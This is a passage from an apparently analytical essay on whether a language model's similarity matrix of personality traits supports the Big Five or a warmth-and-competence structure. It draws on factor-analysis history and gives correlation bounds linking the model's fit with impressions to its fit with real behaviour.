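where each p is an axis's share of the variation. Five equal axes would give exactly 5, so it is tempting to see the Big Five in this figure. But the squares of 0.37 and 0.22 already add up to 0.185, out of a total of 0.194. The value is close to 5 because there are two large axes and a long tail of small ones, and it would be much the same if the tail had nothing to do with the Big Five.

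The choice of scales affects the size and order of the axes, as the choice of emotion words did in Hollowell's study. If 142 of the 385 scales measured only competence and 85 measured only warmth, the two axes would account for 37% and 22% for that reason alone. Removing half of the competence scales would make warmth the larger axis, at 27% against 23%, without any change in the model.

Disagreements of this kind are older than language models. Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, recounts that Raymond Cattell claimed at least a dozen factors, but that others who analysed his variables found only five. The psychologist Donald Fiske's results also differed from Cattell's, and Johnson (2023) lists several possible reasons. Fiske used only 22 of Cattell's 35 scales, the two studies involved different raters and different people to rate, and the researchers used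 different forms of factor analysis. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal tried to settle the question by reanalysing both sets of data along with ratings of US Air Force personnel.

Researchers who agree on the number of axes still have to decide where to place them. The circle of eight traits that Romer and Revelle used has one axis from dominant to submissive and another from warm to cold. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives one from extraverted to introverted and another from arrogant to unassuming. The similarity matrix stays the same, so a model that fits the matrix perfectly gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other.

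Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992), in *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*, paired each of the Big Five factors with each of the others, which gives ten circles, and described narrower traits as blends of two factors. The method produced 34 well-defined facets out of a possible 45 when applied to 636 sets of ratings on 540 adjectives. A word that blends two factors can support a five-dimensional theory or a circular one, depending on how the researcher describes it.

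Human brain data can also fail to distinguish between theories. Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) describe a study that used four theories of how people perceive others to predict brain responses to famous people. All four predicted the responses successfully, including those based on personality and on attitudes to social groups. A model that combined them into three dimensions did better than any of the four.

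A useful test for Qwen would be to remove the two largest axes from both the human and the model matrices and check whether the remainders still match. If they do, the model's matrix contains finer distinctions that human raters also make, and researchers could ask whether the Big Five describes those distinctions better than its rivals do. If they don't, the original match supports warmth and competence but adds no further support for the Big Five.

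### From impressions to persons

Geng and colleagues' result is strong evidence that one model contains much of the structure of people's shared impressions of fictional characters. That structure matters in its own right because impressions affect whom people trust and hire. A model that captures it may help predict how readers will see a character or an applicant, including where their impressions are unfair.

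Whether the model also reflects the structure of real people depends on how well impressions track behaviour. Let a be the correlation between the model and impressions, and b the correlation between impressions and behaviour, all measured over the same pairs of traits. The correlation between the model and behaviour must then lie between

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a × b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

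If the model's correlation with impressions (a) is 0.765 and the correlation between impressions and behaviour (b) is 0.25, the average in Shweder and D'Andrade's review, then the model's correlation with behaviour could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.81. The model could match people's behaviour closely, not at all, or in reverse. If better records of behaviour raised b to 0.8, the lowest possible correlation would be 0.23, so the same fit would have to reflect some of the structure of people's behaviour. If b stayed at 0.25, even a perfect match with impressions would give a correlation of only 0.25 with behaviour.
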